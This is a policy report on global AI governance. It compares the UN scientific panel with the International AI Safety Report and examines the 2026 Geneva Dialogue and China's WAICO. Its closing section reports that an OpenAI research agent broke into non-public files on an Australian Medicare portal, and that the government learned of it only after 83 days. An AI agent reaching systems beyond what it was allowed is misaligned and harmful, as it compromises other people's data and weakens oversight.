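| Who runs the secretariat | The UN's digital office | The British government's AI institute |
| Subject | Benefits and risks of AI, except military uses | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |

The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world than the International AI Safety Report, since most of the governments that could vote on the panel's members could not nominate an adviser to the report. A small country may still have better access to the report. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda could each nominate an adviser because they had attended the Bletchley summit, but neither Kenya nor Rwanda has a national on the UN panel.

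The International AI Safety Report gives companies a clearer role than the UN panel does. They can correct mistakes and point out missing evidence without becoming authors. Its acknowledgements list 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and two African firms, Digital Umuganda and Qhala, but no Chinese company. On the UN panel, a few company employees help decide what the text will say, but none works for the developer at the centre of the September brief. Neither arrangement requires companies to disclose anything.

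The UN panel's review repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, including for the warning that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. A claim that appears in both reviews should therefore not count as two independent confirmations.

### What a ministry without AI specialists can do with them

Suppose a company offers Nepal's health ministry a chatbot for rural clinics, and nobody at the ministry knows how to test it. The UN panel's July report can at least help officials ask better questions. The panel concluded that AI is not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted and tested it for the local language and culture. The ministry could refuse to sign a contract until the company provides results from tests conducted in Nepali. The panel also advises evaluating the whole system, including its tools and users, so good scores for the underlying model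 would not be enough.

In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. An official who has read this might ask where a chatbot will send a patient who needs a doctor, which may matter more than the choice of model. A company would also find such questions harder to dismiss when they come from a UN document.

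The International AI Safety Report is more useful for officials who are writing rules for frontier models or preparing for an international meeting, because it covers severe risks and safeguards in much more detail. It is also much longer, and readers without a technical background would do best to start with the summary for policymakers.

The ministry cannot use either document to determine whether a particular new model is safe, or to choose between two products. The September brief appeared two months after OpenAI confirmed its role in the break-in, which would have been too late for a hospital that needed to change its passwords, even though the UN calls its panel an "early-warning system".

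Governments can influence what the panel studies next. The co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the panel has offered to take on tasks that member states set. Nepal could join other countries in asking for a brief on how to buy and test medical AI for languages with little online text. The panel could write this brief without any developer's secrets, and members from Uganda and South Africa run university centres for AI and data science.

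## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN panel presents its findings each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting where governments are supposed to discuss how to respond. Every UN member can attend, and so can companies, researchers and campaigners. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More countries attended it than any of the AI summits, but they could not make binding decisions. The leading frontier developers played little visible part.

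### A forum that cannot negotiate

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the panel in August 2025, in a resolution adopted by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, governments wanted a place to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to help countries use AI for development. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format". A government can propose there, for example, that developers let outsiders test every model before release, but governments cannot adopt the proposal at the Dialogue even if they all agree with it. The co-chairs write a non-binding summary afterwards.

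The Dialogue also covers only civilian AI, although Secretary-General António Guterres used his opening speech to call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

This weak mandate probably made consensus possible, because governments that disagree about whether to regulate AI at all can still agree to talk about it. Camelli and de Mooij note that the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and on support from existing UN agencies.

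### Six months of consultations

The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. From January 2026 they consulted governments and others online, in person and in writing. They asked what the Dialogue should discuss, how it should work and which existing initiatives it should build on. Brookings reports that they received more than 1,500 written submissions.

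Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other type of participant. Asian and African countries make up somewhat more than half of the UN's members, so the two regions' share of submissions roughly matched their share of the membership, which is rare in AI governance.

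The groups wanted different things. Governments were the only ones to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first.

### Who came to Geneva

The co-chairs' summary puts attendance at over 3,000 people, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Some 163 countries sent delegations, more than 60 of the participants were ministers, and over 1,000 organisations outside government took part. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a count of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. Guterres spoke of 193 nations taking part together. All 193 UN members were invited, but on either count some 20 to 30 did not attend.

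The most senior company representative on the UN's *Featured Attendees (2026)* is Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president. The list also includes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and Yossi Matias, who runs Google Research. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft appear as members of the UN panel, so they were not there to speak for their employers. The list includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or DeepSeek, but it is a selection of prominent guests, so more junior staff from these companies may have attended.

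### What the companies said

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI lasted almost three hours and was the obvious place for a frontier developer to explain itself. None did. Four companies spoke, according to the transcript in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*:

| Company | Business | How it took part | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infosys | IT services | Panel | Global companies need a detailed map between different sets of AI rules |
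| Credal | Software for managing AI at work | Panel | Open technical standards spread fast if they solve practical problems |
| EY | Accounting and consulting | Speakers' list | Good governance means that systems work as intended, not just that they comply |
| Dubai Cable | Cable manufacturing | Speakers' list | A named person should answer for what an AI agent does |

Syed Ahmed of Infosys gave a useful example. He said his company had tried to use an AI model to match the rules of different jurisdictions and found it much harder than expected. He said that "transparency" in an ISO standard means being able to explain a model, while in the EU AI Act it means keeping evidence such as system logs. Two governments could therefore both demand transparency but require quite different work.

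Ravin Thambapillai of Credal described the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Almost everyone in the industry adopted it within 18 months, but the first version lacked proper rules for checking whether an AI system had permission to act, and developers had to add them later. Governments therefore learned about a weakness in a frontier developer's work from another company.

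No speaker on the programme could say what an unreleased model was able to do. Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a member of the UN panel, told the session that the lack of evidence from anyone other than the developers undermines public trust and makes the companies harder to hold to account. No frontier developer spoke in response.

Businesses also made a collective appeal, the *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They asked governments for seven things:

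- investment in energy, broadband and data centres
- wider access to data and computing power
- training in AI skills
- support for local innovators
- flexible rules that work across borders
- more public-private partnerships
- policies on how AI uses data

They said they were already investing in cloud services, training and applications in more languages. They did not offer to share test results, open their models to outside testers or notify governments of accidents. The statement does not list its signatories, so it is unclear whether any frontier developer supported it.

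### How a company gets the floor

A company that wanted to speak in a thematic session could join the speakers' list through the Dialogue's website or accept an invitation to join a panel. Organisations outside government could also apply to co-chair a session, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. In the safety session, the chairs alternated between governments and other speakers. Panellists had three minutes for each answer, and the microphones at the lectern switched off automatically when time ran out. OpenAI would presumably have faced the same limits. The speaker for the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, was cut off when beginning to describe what the agency was doing about AI.

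Rebecca Finlay, one of the session's two leaders, runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies. She nevertheless called for stronger disclosure by AI companies and for independent testing.

Neither companies nor governments vote at the Dialogue. However, only states are members of the General Assembly, which wrote the Dialogue's mandate and can change it, so a frontier developer that wants a different mandate has to persuade its home state or other governments. This stops large companies from outvoting small countries. A company also loses very little by not attending the Dialogue, since nobody can adopt a rule there in its absence.

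### The American delegation

Aneja and Gupta criticise "the absence of the United States", but they also describe the country as "outside of or peripheral to the Dialogue". The second description is more accurate, because Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office, spoke there about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to Brookings. The UN's featured guests included ministers from China, Russia and India, but no American official. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so it is unsurprising that it sent nobody more senior.

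The low-level American delegation limited what other governments could get from the meeting. The American testing institute has agreements with five leading developers and has evaluated unreleased models. A senior American official could have discussed whether other countries might see some of the results. Without one, other governments could agree that countries should share test results, but the United States, which had the most results to share, had not promised to share any. Aneja and Gupta add that American policy strongly influences smaller and allied countries, so the delegation's low rank also showed those governments how much importance the United States attached to the Dialogue.

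A larger delegation might not have helped much. China sent its industry minister, but PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) observes that neither China nor the United States seems keen to open its laboratories to a multilateral body. It compares them to the United States and the Soviet Union in 1953, when nuclear safeguards looked politically impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency was operating four years later. This is an encouraging sign that rivals can change their minds quickly, but those two governments controlled their own nuclear programmes, whereas most frontier AI laboratories belong to private companies that would also have to let inspectors in.

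The companies had a low profile in Geneva, but they do not avoid international meetings. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were due at the G7 summit in France, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). AI executives had a working lunch with heads of government at the summit. Brookings notes that France also involved Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, so a few developing countries were present, but only by invitation.

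The AI for Good Global Commission, another new body, held its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. It has about 44 members, including leaders from Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Executives seem willing to join a forum that gives them time with national leaders, especially to discuss investment and access, but they have less reason to wait for a three-minute speaking slot to answer questions about safety.

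### Four areas of agreement

In their summary, published in September, the co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces them:

- AI can bring large benefits, provided that countries weigh them against the risks and build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
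- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to cooperate.

None of the co-chairs' four areas is specifically about frontier risk, and they do not include pre-release testing, loss of control or what developers should disclose. Protecting children comes closest to a demand on developers, and Guterres had been much more precise about it in his opening speech. According to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, he called for a pledge that no company would release a system children can use without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. He also wanted "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared methods for verifying their risks.

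In the safety session, France wanted governments to work together on independent evaluation of models before release. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry pointed out that if an AI system fails in one country, regulators in other countries have no guaranteed way to find out before the same failure happens in their own. Qinghua Lu, an Australian member of the UN panel, said nobody should deploy a system whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the government. Costa Rica proposed work to finish before the 2027 Dialogue, including comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages.

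Finlay and her co-lead, Costa Rica's science minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, included independent testing, disclosure and incident reporting in their oral summaries of the session, but these ideas did not become one of the four areas of agreement.

### Did development push safety aside?

The four areas reflect what governments had asked for in the consultations. Three legal scholars who read the states' statements found in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that universal access to AI was the recurring theme. Governments often called for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should stop AI development from threatening peace or security. They also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the statement by the G77 and China did not mention human rights.

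The search for agreement probably favoured development as well. Almost any government can support better training and more computing power, because these cost a frontier developer nothing and may win it customers. A rule on pre-release testing would burden a few companies and their home states, so it is much less likely to appear in a list of shared points, even if most participants want it.

Pakistan's delegate argued that the two subjects belong together, saying that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess" and that without help developing countries would have to "accept assurances of safety they have no means to verify for themselves". Latvia, which is much richer but has a language with only about two million speakers, also asked for capacity-building so that every country could help evaluate AI.

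Training people to test AI models contributes to both development and safety, as when a team in Islamabad learns to check a chatbot in Urdu. But broadband networks and data centres do not enable a government to tell whether a model is dangerous, and governments could spend a great deal on capacity without hiring any testers. Trained testers also need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, and the four areas of agreement cover capacity-building but not disclosure.

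### Why attending is harder for small delegations

Two of the Dialogue's four themes were AI's opportunities and the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists both sessions at the same time on Monday afternoon. A ministry with one AI specialist therefore had to miss one of the two discussions that mattered most to many poorer countries.

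The same delegate also had other events to cover. The World Summit on the Information Society Forum ran in Geneva from 6 to 10 July, and the AI for Good Global Summit from 7 to 10 July. China's large AI conference in Shanghai began a week later. Holding events together can let a delegate attend several for the price of one flight, but this helps less if the sessions overlap or the delegate also has a full-time job at home.

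In the safety session, the chairs called Austria, Botswana, Togo, Iran and Bulgaria, but nobody came forward. Mastercard also missed its turn. Nobody explained the absences, though the delegates may have been in another room. Austria's absence suggests that poverty was not the only cause, but a large delegation can more easily keep somebody in every room until its turn comes.

Others could not attend because of visa problems. Geetha Raju, of the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology, was due to propose a system for reporting AI incidents. She could not get a visa at such short notice, so a colleague read her statement. Ten months earlier, Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had warned that meetings in Geneva and New York could create financial, travel and visa barriers.

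Attendance also does not guarantee that anyone will use a participant's contribution. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a related event in Geneva complained that multilateral forums rarely reveal how contributions shape the results. At the end of the safety session, the organisers asked everyone to write a priority on a Post-it note and hand it in at the exit. The co-chairs promised to consider the notes, but a delegate from Lesotho could not tell whether a particular note had influenced the final text.

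### The Global Fund for AI

Guterres told the Dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year. He called public spending on AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison and announced two ways to narrow the gap.

The first was a UN-supported network for sharing training and expertise. More than 20 governments had already nominated centres to join it. The second was a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Guterres said he would soon send his recommendations to the General Assembly. He did not give an amount in the speech or announce any contributions, so the fund was still a proposal when the meeting ended.

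The UN advisory body's earlier estimate of $350 million to $1 billion a year gives some idea of the scale. Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of the private investment Guterres mentioned. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) likewise called for financing and measurable progress on promises governments had already made.

How the fund divides its money would matter as much as its size. The fund could easily spend most of its money on computing power, and much of that would go to the American companies that design the chips. Small testing institutes would need only a modest share, by the rough estimate given earlier for Kenya. It would be reasonable for companies to contribute, given what they spend on data centres, but the fund would then need rules to stop them from choosing which institutes it supports.

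### Is a universal forum worth having without authority?

Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms that delegates discussed, so another conversation adds little. The Dialogue has no legal power to turn statements into obligations. Aneja and Gupta also complain that participants rarely identified who was responsible. Delegates talked about the concentration of AI development, for instance, without examining the choices of particular frontier companies or of governments that promote AI despite its harms.

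The speeches in the safety session largely support this complaint. Speakers warned about "a small number of states and firms" or "a few powerful nations". OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the American government test their models, and a delegate could have asked them by name to offer Kenya or Brazil something similar. Diplomatic habit discourages such requests, and they are awkward to make to a company that has not spoken.

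Supporters of the Dialogue reply that its value is its legitimacy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* describes the UN as the only forum where every country can help shape global governance. If ten rich countries write a safety standard, other governments can fairly object that they weren't consulted, even if the standard is technically excellent. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) makes the same case but acknowledges that as more countries take part, it becomes harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

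Legitimacy matters most when a forum makes decisions that people need to accept, and the Dialogue makes none. Defending it as legitimate therefore describes what it could become more than what it does now. But its lack of authority is not a good reason to abolish it. The earlier AI summits had no more legal power, and without the Dialogue most of the 163 delegations would lose their only regular opportunity to question frontier AI policy in front of all the others. Several experts at a private Brookings discussion in July thought the Geneva meeting had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to influence the direction of AI governance.

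### Proposals for reform

Camelli and de Mooij work at the Center on International Cooperation, which is part of New York University. Six months before Geneva, they proposed that governments use the first two Dialogues to prepare a Global AI Governance Roadmap. It would be a single framework with six annexes, on these subjects:

- a common way to evaluate frontier models
- the integrity of information
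- access to computing power, data and skills
- governments' own use of AI
- compatibility between national rules
- the division of work among international institutions

The first annex is the most relevant to countries without technical visibility. The UN panel and national regulators would help develop shared tests and risk categories, and the framework would set thresholds for what companies must disclose. Camelli and de Mooij want companies to take an active part rather than merely volunteer information. They also warn that small states could end up negotiating with firms whose technical knowledge gives them political influence.

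Governments would have to negotiate the annexes, but the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum. The General Assembly would need to change the mandate or start separate talks. De Mooij's more recent advice, in the center's September article, is less ambitious. He thinks the next co-chairs should work towards common understandings on a few priorities, and that their success will depend on the months between the two meetings.

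Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from harms that are already well documented. For those harms, they say it should set clear expectations for companies and governments, including mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits. They also want a formal process for including evidence from affected communities in the Dialogue's findings, and regular regional meetings with enough money and authority to shape its agenda.

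The Dialogue cannot enforce anything, but Aneja and Gupta also suggest equipping governments with practical tools, such as disclosure requirements and standards for buying AI. For example, the UN could publish a model contract that requires a company to supply test results before a ministry pays. A company might still refuse a small buyer such as Nepal, so the contract would work better if many governments adopted it together.

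In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the safety session, go further than the four areas of agreement. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, and to publish their safety protocols. For the UN, they suggest a formal channel from the scientific panel to the Dialogue, and a shared safety baseline drawn from existing texts such as the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code. They also propose a trust fund to help poorer participants attend, like the one that supports the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The fund is probably the easiest of these proposals to set up, since it needs only a few willing donors, but it would not have solved Raju's problem unless the invitations had also gone out earlier.

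### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Saint Kitts and Nevis is a Caribbean state with about 50,000 people, while South Korea has its own AI institute and belongs to the international testing network. The UN panel's next annual report will inform the discussion.

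New York has a practical advantage for small countries because almost all UN members keep a permanent mission there, so at least one diplomat can attend without flying in. An AI specialist from the capital would still need to fly in and get a US visa. The UN has scheduled the Dialogue back to back with its annual forum on science, technology and innovation. This may let delegates attend both on one trip, but it will also stretch small teams over more days.

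The New York meeting will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first committed to holding the Dialogue. The review is a natural occasion for them to reconsider the Dialogue's powers. They will also have to decide whether to continue the Dialogue, because its current mandate provides for no meetings after New York.

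## China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Unlike the UN Dialogue, China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is permanent, with its own treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai. By November 2026 it had 38 members, most of them low- or middle-income countries. China promises them training, technology and downloadable models, but none of its announced plans would require a Chinese developer to disclose anything to them.

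### From proposal to treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) described the Shanghai headquarters as provisional at that stage. The proposal built on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, and on a 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building that China sponsored.

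Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the treaty on 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) gives 29 signatories. That matches AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), which has 10 African countries, 12 Asian countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, with China as the 29th.

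Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry put the total at 38 on 9 November, according to 曹 and 孙's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

China had just become the first country to ratify the treaty. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026). The ministry's spokesman was still talking about getting the organisation running, so WAICO exists mostly on paper.

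### The members

The Chinese announcement of the signing named only five countries besides China. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Together, these accounts identify 22 of the 38 members and give the regions of 37. The income groups below are the World Bank's from 2025.

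| Region | Members | Identified, low- or middle-income | Identified, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 16 | China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam | Brunei (high-income) |
| Africa | 13 | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | |
| Europe | 4 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia | Russia (high-income) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica | Venezuela (unclassified) |

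Almost every African country is below the high-income line, so at least 28 of the 38 members must be too. None of the 22 belongs to the international network of testing institutes.

### What the treaty covers

The Foreign Ministry describes WAICO as an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is supposed to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", so safety is part of its formal purpose. Safety is much less prominent in the work programme that Chinese state television outlined, which the business news service Yicai carried in 第一财经's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026):

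- build AI capacity in developing countries through training, technical cooperation and joint research
- match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects
- support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact

The programme does not mention safety tests, risk thresholds or incident reports. RCC lists promoting safe and trustworthy AI among WAICO's objectives, but the main functions it gives are common technical standards, systems that work together, and open-source software.

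The treaty also has provisions on structure, decision-making and membership. The official summaries promise "sovereign equality" and consultation but do not explain how members vote or who pays. These details could matter a great deal to Dominica, which has about 70,000 people. If every member has one vote, Dominica's vote formally equals China's. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also initiated, votes depend largely on how much capital a member holds. China has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. WAICO is not a bank and need not adopt this system, but a host that provides most of the money and staff would have considerable influence even with one vote.

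Only governments signed the treaty, and the summaries describe no seat or advisory council for companies, Chinese or foreign. Companies would presumably take part as suppliers, through supply-and-demand matching. The summaries also mention no safety promises like those companies made at Seoul.

### What China has delivered so far

| Offer | Available by November 2026 | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A visiting-scholar programme at Fudan University in Shanghai, separate from WAICO | Courses, exchanges and joint research |
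| Models | Chinese models that anyone can already download | More high-performance open models |
| Computing power | Nothing specific to members | Better access to AI technology and services, with no amount given |
| Standards | The treaty's general aims | Common technical standards |

Fudan announced its programme during the July conference, according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*. A speaker quoted in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) promised more open models. The conference also produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and the other on ethical governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

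After four months, with members still ratifying its treaty, it is too early to expect much more from WAICO. It is also too early to credit it with things that would have existed anyway, such as the DeepSeek models that Kenya can download whether or not it joins.

Computing power may be the hardest of these promises to keep. *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO* (Khalid, 2026), an article by a Pakistani columnist, presents access to it as one of the members' main aims. Africa has only about 260 data centres, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States and around 369 in China, according to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan, though data centres vary enormously in size. A company can let the whole world copy its model at almost no cost, but a chip that runs a Tanzanian hospital's chatbot cannot do other work at the same time. American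 export controls also limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, so China has little computing power to spare.

### Would members learn more about frontier risk?

Cai and Guan argue that it is easy to put developing countries on a list of signatories, but that real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models, regulate what they buy, build datasets and get computing power. This is a good test for any organisation of this kind. It is also unlikely to reflect hostility to China's organisation, since Cai and Guan work for a Chinese university and published their argument in Shanghai in the same month as the signing.

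WAICO could meet part of this need fairly soon. If its training covers how to design tests, officials in Tanzania could learn to check downloadable Chinese models in Kiswahili before a ministry uses them. But a course could just as easily teach officials only how to build applications on such models, and the announced programme leaves room for either.

Members would still have no access to developers' internal information, and WAICO's announced functions do not include collecting it. According to the television outline, joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. This was presumably meant to reassure poorer members that they would be free to build their own systems, but it also reassures Chinese developers.

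The Chinese government could share some of what it already knows with WAICO's members. Since 2023 it has required companies to complete a security assessment before they offer certain generative AI services to the Chinese public. These assessments deal heavily with political content, which would be of limited use to a government such as Tanzania's, but they show that a Chinese regulator can obtain information from developers before a launch. China has not promised to share any of this information. Even if it shared this information, members would learn nothing about unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

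So far, WAICO looks more likely to improve its members' access to Chinese technology than their understanding of frontier risk. A government that lacks both may well need access more urgently.

### A real offer or a way to gain influence?

Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). There is good evidence of such a call. Governments had put capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, and the UN's Global Fund for AI was still a proposal when China held its signing ceremony.

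UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. His support gives the organisation some legitimacy, although it would be difficult for a secretary-general to discourage a new body that promises to support the UN. Members remain free to cooperate with anyone else, which suggests that China does not want an exclusive bloc.

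Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* treated the 2025 proposal as a challenge to American-led rule-making. Much of what has happened since is consistent with that view. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and was the first to ratify its treaty. The work programme encourages members to carry out "AI Plus" projects, named after China's policy for spreading AI through its economy. Common technical standards could also favour Chinese suppliers if Chinese companies draft most of them, because a ministry that builds its services around one country's systems will find it expensive to switch.

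The setting was also commercial. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) listed the treaty alongside industrial deals, but India and the United States had promoted business at the New Delhi summit too.

Both readings can be true, because a country usually gains influence by offering something others want. Watching the contracts would be more useful than choosing between the readings. Cai and Guan recommend that developing countries insist on clauses that prevent lock-in. Such a clause might let Laos keep its data in a standard format and move a public service from a Chinese model to a French one. If WAICO put clauses like this into its template agreements, that would be fairly strong evidence that it was more than a sales channel. Training that covered only Chinese products would be evidence against this.

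### Why some countries joined and others stayed away

Existing ties to China explain part of the membership. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a declaration issued by the leaders of nine countries in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group. All nine countries have signed the WAICO treaty. India belongs to the group but is not among the nine.

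Diplomatic ties do not explain why every country joined. Cai and Guan warn against treating the Global South as a single bloc, and their categories suggest different motives for joining. They place Brazil among the countries that want technological and regulatory autonomy, which a second source of technology would support. Most African Union members put development first. Caribbean states such as Dominica tend to rely on rules and support from larger organisations, so joining another one may bring help they could not afford themselves.

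At the Geneva Dialogue, Pakistan's delegate said that countries could not trust AI they had no means to assess. Less than two weeks later, Pakistan joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which offers training but has not yet promised help with such assessments.

Joining also seems to commit members to very little. The announced programme does not require them to buy Chinese systems, adopt Chinese law or change their other partnerships.

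The Shanghai conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, so many governments attended but did not sign. Some may only have been slow, since eight more signed within about two weeks. The original 29 signatories did not include the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or any EU member. The Trump administration was unlikely to join any new global AI body, especially a Chinese one. American allies had further reasons for caution, because they depend on American chips and already had their own forums. A country without strong ties to either side might reasonably wait to see who pays and whether the training is good.

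### What two rival groups would mean for small states

Countries have not yet split into two complete blocs. Laos and Vietnam belong to both WAICO and the G7's friends group for the Hiroshima code. Tanzania joined WAICO after endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which China and the United States also supported. A small country can therefore take training from Shanghai and testing guidance from London, and may get better terms from each while they compete for its support.

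This advantage would shrink if membership became exclusive. Washington could refuse chips or early test results to countries that use Chinese systems, and Beijing could keep its best training for governments that adopt WAICO's standards. A large country such as Brazil could probably resist both pressures, but Laos would have more trouble and might have to choose a supplier before it had anyone able to compare the products.

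Two sets of standards would be expensive even without an ultimatum. A small software company in Togo might have to document its product once for customers who follow WAICO's rules and again for customers in Europe. Small delegations would also have more meetings to attend.

Testing could suffer as well. Kenya and Tanzania have good reason to share a testing team, but Kenya belongs to the network of testing institutes and Tanzania belongs to WAICO. A joint team could test both American and Chinese models, as long as neither group forbids its member from sharing what it learns.

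Cai and Guan think developing countries are unlikely to form a united third bloc soon, because their needs and abilities differ too much. They expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. They also recommend that regions recognise one another's testing tools. This would suit small states, which could pool their few experts without having to agree about China.

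## The breach of an Australian health database and the question of who must be told

None of WAICO's announced functions would warn a member that an AI system had broken into its computers. Australia, a much richer country, had no reliable way to get such a warning either. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website there, and OpenAI told the government 83 days later.

### The dates

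OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. The agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. As of late September, Services Australia, which runs the portal, had no evidence that anyone's personal records were involved.

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York. The first draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

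| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address that takes security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
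| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and reports it to the government's cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises publicly | 102 |

OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days. The company found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", apparently prompted by the Hugging Face incident in July. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had a written record of the breach but had not yet told the Australian government.

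In its email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had found and used, and offered to brief the agency. People who handle public tips presumably see many reports of weaknesses in government websites, so this one may not have looked urgent.

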